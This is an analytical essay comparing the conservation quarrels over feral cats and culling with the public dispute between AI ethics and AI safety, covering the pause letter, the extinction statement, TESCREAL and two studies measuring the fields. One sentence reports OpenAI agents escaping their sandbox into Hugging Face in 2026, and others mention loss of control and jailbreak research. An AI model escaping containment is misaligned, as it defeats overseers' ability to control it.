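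The review also said that the movement had room for people who would kill in rare cases to save a species. But *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice* (2022) argued that if supporters can accept harmful methods, they are offering nothing new. Within three years, critics had called the movement both a grave danger and no different from existing conservation practice.

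### The quarrel over cats

The same argument arises over pet cats. In 2013 Scott Loss, Tom Will and Peter Marra estimated in *Nature Communications* that free-roaming cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the mainland United States, and that cats without owners do most of the killing. They multiplied the number of birds a cat kills, taken from local studies, by the number of cats. Nobody had counted the ownerless cats, so they used a range of 30 million to 80 million, which alone could change the answer almost threefold. A later project tried to settle this kind of dispute in Washington by counting the city's cats.

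Cat advocates attacked the estimate and defended programmes that neuter stray cats and return them to the street. In a 2018 *Conservation Biology* article, *Merchants of doubt in the free-ranging cat conflict*, Loss and Marra accused them of spreading misinformation. The title came from a book about scientists who cast doubt on climate change and the dangers of smoking. William Lynn and five colleagues, including Wallach, replied the next year with *A moral panic over cats*. They said that people who questioned the science or ethics of removing cats were not deniers, and that the comparison with tobacco companies was false.

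Loss and Marra were right that some advocates claimed more for neutering than the evidence supported, and that cats kill a great many birds. But advocates who call the estimate of bird deaths uncertain are also right, and even an exact total would not show how much cats reduce bird populations. The tobacco comparison also implies that the advocates are acting for money, when most are volunteers who feed stray cats.

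Both sides also had reasons for distrust beyond the statistics. In 2011 a court in Washington convicted a bird researcher at the National Zoo of trying to poison feral cats. In their 2016 book *Cat Wars*, Marra and the writer Chris Santella wrote that the ecological ideal was to remove all free-roaming cats "by any means necessary". Cat advocates quoted the phrase for years.

People on opposite sides of the dispute came close to agreeing on whether one Australian cull made sense. The government had set a target of killing 2 million feral cats by 2020. Wallach and David Ramp had proposed in 2015 that Australia accept feral cats as native animals, and Hayward and colleagues later cited this proposal as proof of how extreme the movement was. But in 2019 Don Driscoll, who co-wrote the article on science denialism, and other ecologists published a critique of the target in *Conservation Letters*.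 Wallach and colleagues cited that critique in support of their own case a year later.

### Three levels of conflict

In a 2014 paper in *Biological Conservation*, Francine Madden and Brian McQuinn offered an explanation for quarrels like this. Their model, adapted from the work of mediators in human conflicts, has three levels. The dispute is the question people are openly arguing about, such as whether to poison mice. Under it there may be an unresolved history of earlier disputes that people feel ended unfairly. The deepest level is identity, where people believe the other side threatens who they are. Madden and McQuinn argue that a settlement of the dispute alone will not last if history or identity is also involved.

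All three levels appear in this dispute. Hayward and colleagues refer to "conservation disasters" that animal advocacy groups caused, and cite the activists who released 8,000 mink in England in 1998. Wallach and colleagues cite a New Zealand school event at which children drowned baby possums in buckets, and a healthy young giraffe that Copenhagen Zoo killed and dissected in public. Each side held the other responsible for what people like them had done, though neither the ecologists nor the philosophers had taken part in these acts.

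The dispute was also about what counts as conservation. Driscoll and Watson wrote that compassionate conservation "is not conservation". Wallach and colleagues replied that it was time to change the definition.

The model describes the quarrel better than it predicts it. Almost any long argument involves some history and wounded pride, so it is hard to imagine one that would not fit. The model also suggests that a dispute gradually becomes a conflict over identity, but the 2018 article contained remarks about xenophobia and fundamentalism before most of the replies appeared. The model does usefully predict that clearing up the facts and the wording won't end a conflict over identity. The response to Coghlan and Cardilini's clarifications fits that prediction, although critics may simply have found the clarifications unconvincing.

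### Hostility between similar groups

Conservationists and their compassionate critics fought hard even though both oppose much greater harms, such as tree-clearing. Psychologists have found that such conflict between similar groups is fairly common. Judith White and Ellen Langer use the term "horizontal hostility" for the dislike that members of a minority feel towards a similar but more mainstream group. In one study by White and colleagues, vegans thought less of vegetarians than vegetarians thought of vegans. On this theory, compassionate conservationists should have been the harsher side, but their opponents were at least as harsh, so the theory fits this dispute poorly.

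A 2004 review of many experiments, by Jolanda Jetten, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes, found that similarity to another group makes people stress the differences mainly when they identify strongly with their own group. That finding fits the dispute better, since someone who writes an article defending a profession probably cares a lot about belonging to it.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Ngaio Beausoleil works in conservation welfare, the field closest to compassionate conservation. In *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* (2020), she found herself more similar to compassionate conservation's supporters than different. She worried that "first, do no harm" could have dire consequences for animals, but she described this as something she struggled with and did not speculate about anyone's motives.

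Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher's research on how groups split may explain the difference. They studied the Italian Communist Party, which broke up after its leaders changed its name, and the Church of England after it decided to ordain women. In both, people tended to leave when they thought a change had destroyed the group's identity, not merely because they disliked it. Wallach and her critics both claimed the word "conservation", and only one of their definitions could prevail. Beausoleil had another name for her own work, so she did not need to defend a claim to "conservation".

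This explanation would also account for why a project meant to connect conservation and animal welfare ended up dividing them. The name "animal welfare in conservation" would have suggested an addition to conservationists' work, whereas "compassionate conservation" implied that ordinary conservation was not compassionate. Hayward and colleagues complained that compassion was already part of good practice. But the explanation rests on one case and on what the participants chose to publish, and nobody seems to have tested it by asking them.

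### What other conservationists think

The articles make conservation look more divided than it probably is, because a few people wrote a large share of them. Coghlan and Cardilini took 117 critical passages from the 11 articles, and just over half came from three articles, by Hayward and colleagues (30), Callen and colleagues (26), and Griffin and colleagues (5). Largely the same team wrote all three. Of the 35 people who signed Hayward's 2019 article, 31 also signed Callen's, and all five who signed Griffin's had signed Hayward's too. On the other side, Wallach, Bekoff, Batavia and Ramp signed both the 2018 and the 2020 articles.

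The two teams were also linked through J. Baird Callicott, who in 1988 had urged the movements to stop squabbling. Both thanked him for help with their articles.

The best survey of the profession is by Chris Sandbrook and colleagues, who questioned 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries and published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2019. They found wide differences of opinion but no separate camps, and called the movement "diverse but not divided". The survey is only indirect evidence on compassionate conservation, because they designed it to study a different dispute, over whether to protect nature for its own sake or for people. The respondents were also volunteers. A smaller poll of scientists in 2020 found varied opinions on non-native species, which fits poorly with both the claim that nativism is the ruling ideology and the view that doubts about it are denial.

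Moderate articles received less attention. In *Consequences Matter*, Johnson, Adams and colleagues (2019) accepted that conservationists have a duty to minimise harm and to use non-lethal methods where feasible, but thought the movement went too far. Many people on both sides could accept that duty, which would already rule out much of what Wallach and colleagues object to, including unmonitored culls.

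### Where the movement stands

*Re-Thinking Felid–Human Entanglements through the Lenses of Compassionate Conservation and Multispecies Studies* (2022) describes how supporters' interests have widened from the early, practical aim of promoting methods that don't kill to questions about what counts as nature. This makes the philosophy richer but gives wildlife managers less help with problems such as controlling rats.

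Some of the dispute has since returned to questions of evidence. In a 2025 review in *BioScience*, Wallach and Erick Lundgren found that the evidence that foxes and cats drove Australian mammals to extinction is much weaker than most ecologists assume. Many specialists on those mammals disagree, and results from fenced reserves support them, since Australian ecologists have brought back several species by keeping foxes and cats out. More research could narrow this disagreement.

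The critics' fear that the movement would turn governments against culling has not come true in the countries where they argued most. In November 2025 New Zealand added feral cats to the list of predators it aims to eradicate by 2050.

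## How the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety hardened

The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is more personal than the one over compassionate conservation, in which the two sides had done each other little harm except in print. Google pushed out two leading AI ethics researchers after a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of AI, and some of their allies resent people who now warn that AI could cause human extinction but did not defend the researchers at the time.

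### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that large language models, which learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text, use a lot of energy, repeat the prejudices of the internet and fool readers into thinking that somebody means the words. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a stochastic parrot strings likely words together without knowing what they mean.

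*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru in a last-minute video call that November to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would arrange to leave if she didn't get one. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her. The company's research chief said the paper had ignored relevant work. Google fired Mitchell early in 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files. The Daily Dot reported that Gebru also faced a wave of online harassment.

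This dispute had nothing to do with human extinction, and an AI safety researcher could have written parts of the paper. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote that systems built to mimic people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms" (quoted in Willison, 2023). But the firings convinced many people in AI ethics that a company's own critics can't restrain it, and led them to judge anyone who later claimed to be worried about AI by whether that person had spoken up for Gebru and Mitchell.

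In November 2022 Gebru criticised effective altruism in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She called the movement an "overwhelmingly white male group" and argued that it was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She had some grounds for the second claim, since donors with ties to the movement had given early money to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But many of the researchers the movement supported wanted the race to slow down. Someone reposted the article on the movement's forum and labelled it misinformation. The two sides were already hostile four months before the best-known letter on AI risk was published.

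### The pause letter and the reply

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether we should automate away even fulfilling jobs, both subjects that AI ethics researchers already studied. It then asked about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and about "loss of control of our civilization". The institute also wanted a regulator for AI, audits, liability for harm and watermarks to identify synthetic media.

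*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), by Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, answered the letter on 31 March. They supported its proposal for watermarks, which they had made themselves in 2021, and agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They wrote that fears of powerful digital minds belonged to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of AI. They said the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems" and named three: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

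"None" was an exaggeration, since the institute had asked about propaganda, proposed watermarks and objected to the power of tech leaders. But the letter left out discrimination, stolen data and the badly paid people who filter chatbots' output. The omission of discrimination is odd, because the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published the same day as the critics' statement, listed discrimination and bias first among present harms. The institute also said it was grateful to the scholars who worked on these harms and had supported the European Union's AI Act. The criticism would have been much harder to make if the letter had said the same.

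Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype" in the AI Snake Oil article *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and so helps advertise the product.

Kapoor and Narayanan matched each fear expressed in the letter with an existing problem. They worried less about floods of propaganda than about people trusting wrong answers, and noted that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of the 77 articles an automated tool had drafted for it. On jobs, they cited artists whose work companies had used without payment and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. They feared that hackers would take over AI assistants rather than that civilisation would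 be lost.

They had a good point about evidence. The institute had cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming competitive with humans, and a model's exam results are a poor guide to how well it would do a job. But a warning can make a product sound impressive and still be correct. Kapoor and Narayanan's contrast between security problems and loss of control also looks weak now, because the OpenAI agents that broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face in July 2026 were an example of both.

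### Why the letter failed as a bridge

The institute wanted a pause, and may at most have hoped that the letter would also reconcile the two communities. The letter did well as a petition, with 31,810 signatures. Its list of concerns could have brought the communities together, but it did not, for several reasons.

The people who wrote the letter came mostly from the safety side. The institute's staff drafted it in consultation with the heads of several organisations and with AI experts, of whom they named Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. The institute did not list Gebru or her co-authors among the people it had consulted, but the letter's first footnote cited their paper to support the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The paper does warn of serious risks,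 but one of its main arguments is that language models don't understand anything.

The best-known signatory was Elon Musk. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor, having given it about €3.5 million in 2021. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI, left on bad terms, and set up a rival company that same month. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". But Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. A pause would have hurt those companies the most, so it is hard to see the letter as their marketing.

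The institute's wording made the dispute worse. It wrote of "ever more powerful digital minds", a phrase that Bender would find offensive as well as false. Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2025) counts the "computational metaphor", which likens minds to computers, among the ways the AI business dehumanises people. The institute also included eugenics in a footnote listing technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. It presumably meant that eugenics was bad and that stopping it had been possible. Gebru and colleagues objected that eugenics had done real harm, so "potentially" was the wrong word. They read the footnote as a sign of the attitudes they already suspected.

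The proposed pause would also have done little for people AI had already harmed. It covered only models stronger than GPT-4, so GPT-4 and every older system would have stayed on sale. Audits and liability might have helped, but the institute mentioned them in only one sentence, near the end.

Better drafting of the letter would probably have won over some critics, but probably not Gebru, who had already called effective altruism's version of AI safety dangerous. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, so the two communities could want similar things even when they refused to sign the same letter.

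The institute took a different approach in October 2023, when it co-wrote a letter on licensing with Encode Justice, a youth campaign group. The letter's title mentioned present harms as well as emerging threats. But Encode Justice had not been one of the critics of the pause letter, so the collaboration is only limited evidence of reconciliation.

### Hinton and the extinction statement

In a May 2023 CNN interview about his departure from Google, Geoffrey Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. He also said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, according to an opinion article in West Hawaii Today (2023), but Gebru had not been able to choose when she left Google.

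Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google after organising protests there and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was furious. In an interview with Fast Company, she called Hinton's publicity an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had not been there when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks. Hinton had been comparing the size of two dangers, but Whittaker was talking about who had supported whom, and she could be right about that even if he was right about the dangers.

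On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short so that people who disagreed about other things could sign. The statement avoided some of the pause letter's problems because it had no footnotes to argue over and no mention of digital minds, and the center checked the signatures.

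But the sentence also left out present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to deal with the harm AI was already doing, though far fewer people will have read the press release than the sentence.

This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, which made the accusation of self-interest much more plausible, because they were warning about a product they were spending billions to build. In *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, published by Popular Science, a critic called the statement "self-serving hype". A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of all-powerful machines spurs countries to compete over AI. It also quoted the complaint that such letters draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued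 that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

Some signatories came from outside the AI safety community. They included Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of responsible AI after Gebru left, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe.

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, divides the debate into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who work on present harms, and "warriors", who talk about national security. It notes that many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ. The most famous people who warned of extinction were mostly men with senior posts. When such a man calls a Black woman's concerns less serious, many people will think he is judging more than probabilities, whether or not he meant to.

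### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the most ambitious of the labels, TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. *TESCREAL*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), credits them both with the term and dates it to 2023. Gebru founded DAIR after leaving Google.

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds |
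| Extropianism | An optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s that prizes endless growth |
| Singularitarianism | Machines more intelligent than people will transform the world, perhaps soon |
| Cosmism | Humanity or its successors should spread through space |
| Rationalism | An internet community, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky is central, that tries to reason better |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with limited resources |
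| Longtermism | The far future matters a great deal in deciding what to do now |

Torres explained the acronym in the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Thinkers such as Nick Bostrom had ties to several of these movements, and listing the movements for each person would have made the paper unreadable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the link to eugenics.

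DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most tasks, has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It also argues that racist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies escape accountability.

The idea is still in use. Ahmed (2026) draws on it in *Whose Safety?* to argue that the promised utopia leaves out Black people, and that anti-Black racism is itself a catastrophe. Ahmed adds that fear of apocalypse has not stopped believers from building AGI and even spurs them to build it first. This fits the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, since the founders of both companies said they were worried about the technology.

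The historical links to eugenics are partly real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, including the correlation coefficient, and AI ethics researchers rightly use statistics to expose biased software.

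The bundle also contains people who want opposite things. DAIR's page quotes Torres's view that effective altruists' vision of the future is "more or less identical" to that of effective accelerationists, who want to build powerful AI as fast as possible. That may be true of the distant future, but the accelerationists oppose almost any limit on AI, while more than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and that difference matters to legislators.

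The TESCREAL label hardened the dispute in a way that criticism of the pause letter had not. The institute could have corrected a careless footnote, but researchers who worry about AI can't easily shed a label that someone else defined. Critics in the conservation dispute similarly dwelt on the Sydney researchers' membership of an animal protection group.

### Dismissals from the safety side

Safety advocates usually dismissed AI ethics more quietly, by treating it as a lower priority. The common labels contributed to this. Calling bias a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon pass, although discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future. People who work on extinction sound far-sighted when it is called a "long-term" problem, although many of them expect the danger within ten years. Using "safety" to mean only avoiding extinction leaves out harms such as a biased medical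 system misdiagnosing a woman. The word "ethics", in turn, is unfair to the safety side, since several prominent moral philosophers who work on AI are longtermists.

Yudkowsky and others adopted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" because they thought companies had diluted "safety" to mean stopping chatbots from being rude. Their complaint about the companies was fair, but it could easily sound like contempt for anyone who studied hateful or biased output.

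The AI safety community also had opponents outside AI ethics. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a researcher in the field, jokes that future historians will be confused because AI ethics people lump AI safety people in with accelerationists, accelerationists lump AI safety people in with AI ethics people, and AI safety people want to be friends with both.

Hinton's remark suggests the joke is too kind to the safety side, but the confusion is real. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and tech investor, who called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". Krishnan opposed strict regulation, while most AI ethics researchers wanted more of it, so people who want to do nothing about either kind of harm can also use the distraction argument.

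### Gebru and Bender in 2026

Bender has become more sceptical of the whole subject. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, she and Alex Hanna argue that "boosters", who promise wonders from AI, and "doomers", who fear it, are flip sides of the same coin, as KQED puts it. In posts from 2026, Bender wrote that "AI" is not a coherent set of technologies and described people who cite scientific results from fields they don't know as "wishcasting". Doubting press releases is sensible, but specialists can check a mathematical proof whoever or whatever produced it, so some of these results don't rest on wishful thinking.

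Gebru's public standing has grown. In September 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel" (Associated Press, *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*, 2026).

Gebru appeared on *Democracy Now!* the day after the announcement. That week President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Gebru said that executives such as Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. According to the programme's summary of the interview, reproduced in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company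 CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she warned that claims of existential risk are "overblown".

Gebru went into more detail in November, in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he didn't regard climate change as the existential risk, and said he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She now hears in such talk a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and apocalypse if they don't.

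She also said that companies had amplified their warnings to sell shares and win defence contracts, and were now using the same warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. It is hard to imagine what evidence could count against a theory that explains both wanting to sell shares and not selling them. The host, Gil Duran, made the most contemptuous remark in the interview, calling the people behind these ideas a "Harry Potter sex cult".

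### Replies about motives and power

When accused of hype in 2023, the Future of Life Institute admitted that it might be wrong about AGI but said that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

Staff at AI companies have since made the marketing theory harder to believe. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from leading labs since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said his company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to advertise.

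This is good evidence that many of these people are sincere, but it does not refute Gebru's claim about regulatory capture. An executive who fears catastrophe can still prefer rules that suit his company, and may easily believe those rules are the safest. The voluntary standards of September 2026 support her suspicion, because they let companies look responsible without any legal duty.

Her argument is much weaker against campaigners outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban the product that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell, and a ban is unlikely to benefit either company. More recently, the institute has backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

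Motives therefore deserve more attention here than in the dispute over the Gough Island mice. If a company asks for a licensing law, it matters whether the law would keep out its competitors. But people can judge that from the text of the law, by checking who enforces it and whether small developers can comply. Gebru wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they do, and the Future of Life Institute asked for the same in the letter she condemned.

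## How separate the two AI research communities are

Fairly few people wrote the letters and gave the interviews that set AI ethics and AI safety against each other, but thousands more do research in the two fields. Two teams have tried to measure how far apart the fields are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how papers in each field treat the other.

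### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those matching at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many matches were about something else, so they had a language model remove them. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

The study classed papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. It labelled authors the same way, using the combined terms from all their papers, then excluded anyone with just one paper, which left 4,564 authors.

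Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, as the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same field. That share was 83.1%. The two fields are about the same size, so the share would have been about 51% if researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of field. About 17% of ties crossed between the fields, roughly a third of what chance would produce.

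The clustering is real, but the paper overstates it by describing the 83.1% as work between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Someone whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written one with someone whose papers contain only ethics terms, because the shared paper would have to contain both. The 17% of ties that cross between the fields must therefore involve authors with mixed records, whom the paper seems to have assigned to whichever field was closer. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% have mixed records, 27% have used only safety terms and 22% have used only ethics terms.

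Only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, so many of these authors probably wrote separate papers in each field. Some papers may count as mixed only because the safety terms include "testing" and "validation". A study of biased hiring software, for example, could count as mixed because its abstract mentions validation.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the shortest path between authors, which is the smallest number of co-authorship steps connecting them. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben has written with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe haven't written together, Ana is two steps from Chloe. The table gives the percentage of author pairs within a given number of steps of each other.

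| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

When the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% under the real labels. This suggests some extra distance between the fields. But within five or seven steps, an ethics author is more likely to have a path to a safety author than to another ethics author, so AI ethics looks more scattered than closed. At seven steps, the gap between the cross-field figure and the average within the fields is small enough to be chance.

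### Brokers

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and could easily break down.

The study's own baselines undermine much of this. When the labels were shuffled without changing the network, the same 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths. In any science, a few people run big labs and write with many others, so they would connect any two groups, even two chosen at random. A second baseline kept each author's number of ties but rewired the ties at random, and the figure was 38.3%. The concentration is therefore a real feature of how these authors collaborate, but the split between ethics and safety explains only about five percentage points of it.

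Roytburg and Miller also removed the 100 best-connected authors. The share of paths carried by the top 1% then fell to zero in the real network and both baselines, probably because the top 1% were among the 100 people removed. After they removed 200 authors, the share carried by the top 5% had dropped by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties. They wrote that the real network falls apart much faster than the baselines, but by this measure it changed less than either one. When they published the paper in July 2026, they kept the claim about concentration in the abstract and dropped the sentence about removing authors.

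The homophily figures are better evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile. Without the 400 best-connected authors, homophily (the share of ties that stay within a field) rises from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties that cross between the fields nearly halves. AI safety itself may also depend on a few people. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped the people who wrote 200 AI safety papers and found that a small number with several affiliations held the field together. However, 200 papers that insiders regard as important is a narrow sample.

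A more serious problem with Roytburg and Miller's study is that it left out journals, preprints and company reports. Much AI safety research appears as preprints, so the study probably missed many of the people who worry most about catastrophe. Its "safety" authors also include people who study how to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, some of whom may never have thought about human extinction.

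### Silence and attack

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, split about evenly between AI ethics and AI safety. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it deals with the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the other field's concerns with its own). The combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The counts leave out 19 papers because the model could not get their full text.

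| Mode | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

A confrontational paper rejects the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers list the other field's concerns beside their own without going further. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, usually means applying one field's methods to the other's questions. For example, a researcher might use the safety technique of training a model to follow written principles, and ask whose principles they should be.

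Of all the papers, 95.4% do not engage with the other field and only 32 attack it, a ratio of about 105 to 1. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. When authors do mention it, they do so only in passing about 85% of the time.

Of the AI ethics papers that refer to AI safety, 5.5% confront it, compared with 0.9% of the AI safety papers that refer to AI ethics. AI safety researchers more often mention ethical concerns without discussing what ethics researchers think about them. This matches the public dispute, in which the safety side tended to treat the ethics side's concerns as a lower priority instead of arguing against them.

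To check how reliable these categories are, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, both fairly low. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

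The later scores are not an independent check, because people are more likely to accept an answer after reading an argument for it. The earlier scores are a better guide to how hard the judgement is. The sample of 100 is small. Each paper in it that the model had wrongly labelled disengaged would represent about 34 mislabelled papers in the whole collection, more than all the confrontational papers combined. The true number of confrontational papers could therefore be several times higher. The main result is much safer, since even ten mistakes in the sample would leave disengagement at about 86%.

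Researchers may also attack each other less in papers than elsewhere. Reviewers and editors tend to remove insults before a paper is published. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), researchers argue on social media, at conferences and in public bets. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not cover social media or forums such as LessWrong, where much of AI safety's discussion happens.

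Even the papers that do engage contain little outright rejection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a newer model go through the 163 papers in the three rare modes and record their authors' positions on particular risks and remedies. These authors endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of the 1,254 positions recorded, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and rejected it in only 17 cases. Nobody checked these labels independently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the others.

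### A split or ordinary specialisation

Researchers may ignore the other field out of hostility, or because their topic gives them no reason to mention it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to engage, but they count any paper that scores low on both scales. Someone who writes about noisy training data without mentioning wrongful arrests has not refused to discuss them. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are about making models robust, for instance against people who try to trick them, while none of the 91 bridging or confrontational papers are. The two fields engage with each other mostly over values. About a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones.

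AI ethics and AI safety researchers may rarely write papers together simply because they specialise in different things, as heart surgeons and dermatologists do. Distinguishing a split from specialisation would require comparing them with two neighbouring fields that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and machine translation. Neither team did this. Roytburg and Miller compared the real co-authorship network with random ones, and almost any two specialisms would look separate by that standard.

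Conservation biology and animal welfare science would be another useful comparison, because they do have a quarrel. Neither team studied them, and Sandbrook's survey of conservationists measured opinions, not collaboration, so there is no conservation figure here to compare with the 83.1%. Applying the same method to the two fields' journals would produce one fairly easily. If long quarrels drive researchers apart, there should be even fewer ties between these two fields, although biologists and vets also train separately, which would keep them apart even without a quarrel.

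Silence does more damage where both fields work on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five such problems:

- Researchers in both fields doubt what tests of AI systems can prove. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only be detecting the word "not".
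- A safeguard for one purpose can undo another. Methods that reduce toxic language have also made models more biased against marginalised groups.
- Open-weight models raise questions about misuse and about who holds power, and few researchers have looked for technical answers to both.
- AI systems that are safe one at a time may fail together, for example because they share a component with the same flaw. Only six of the papers that deal with the other field mention this.
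- Competition between developers discourages caution, and public oversight could counter it. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that build bridges discuss oversight, but only one of the 21 such ethics papers does.

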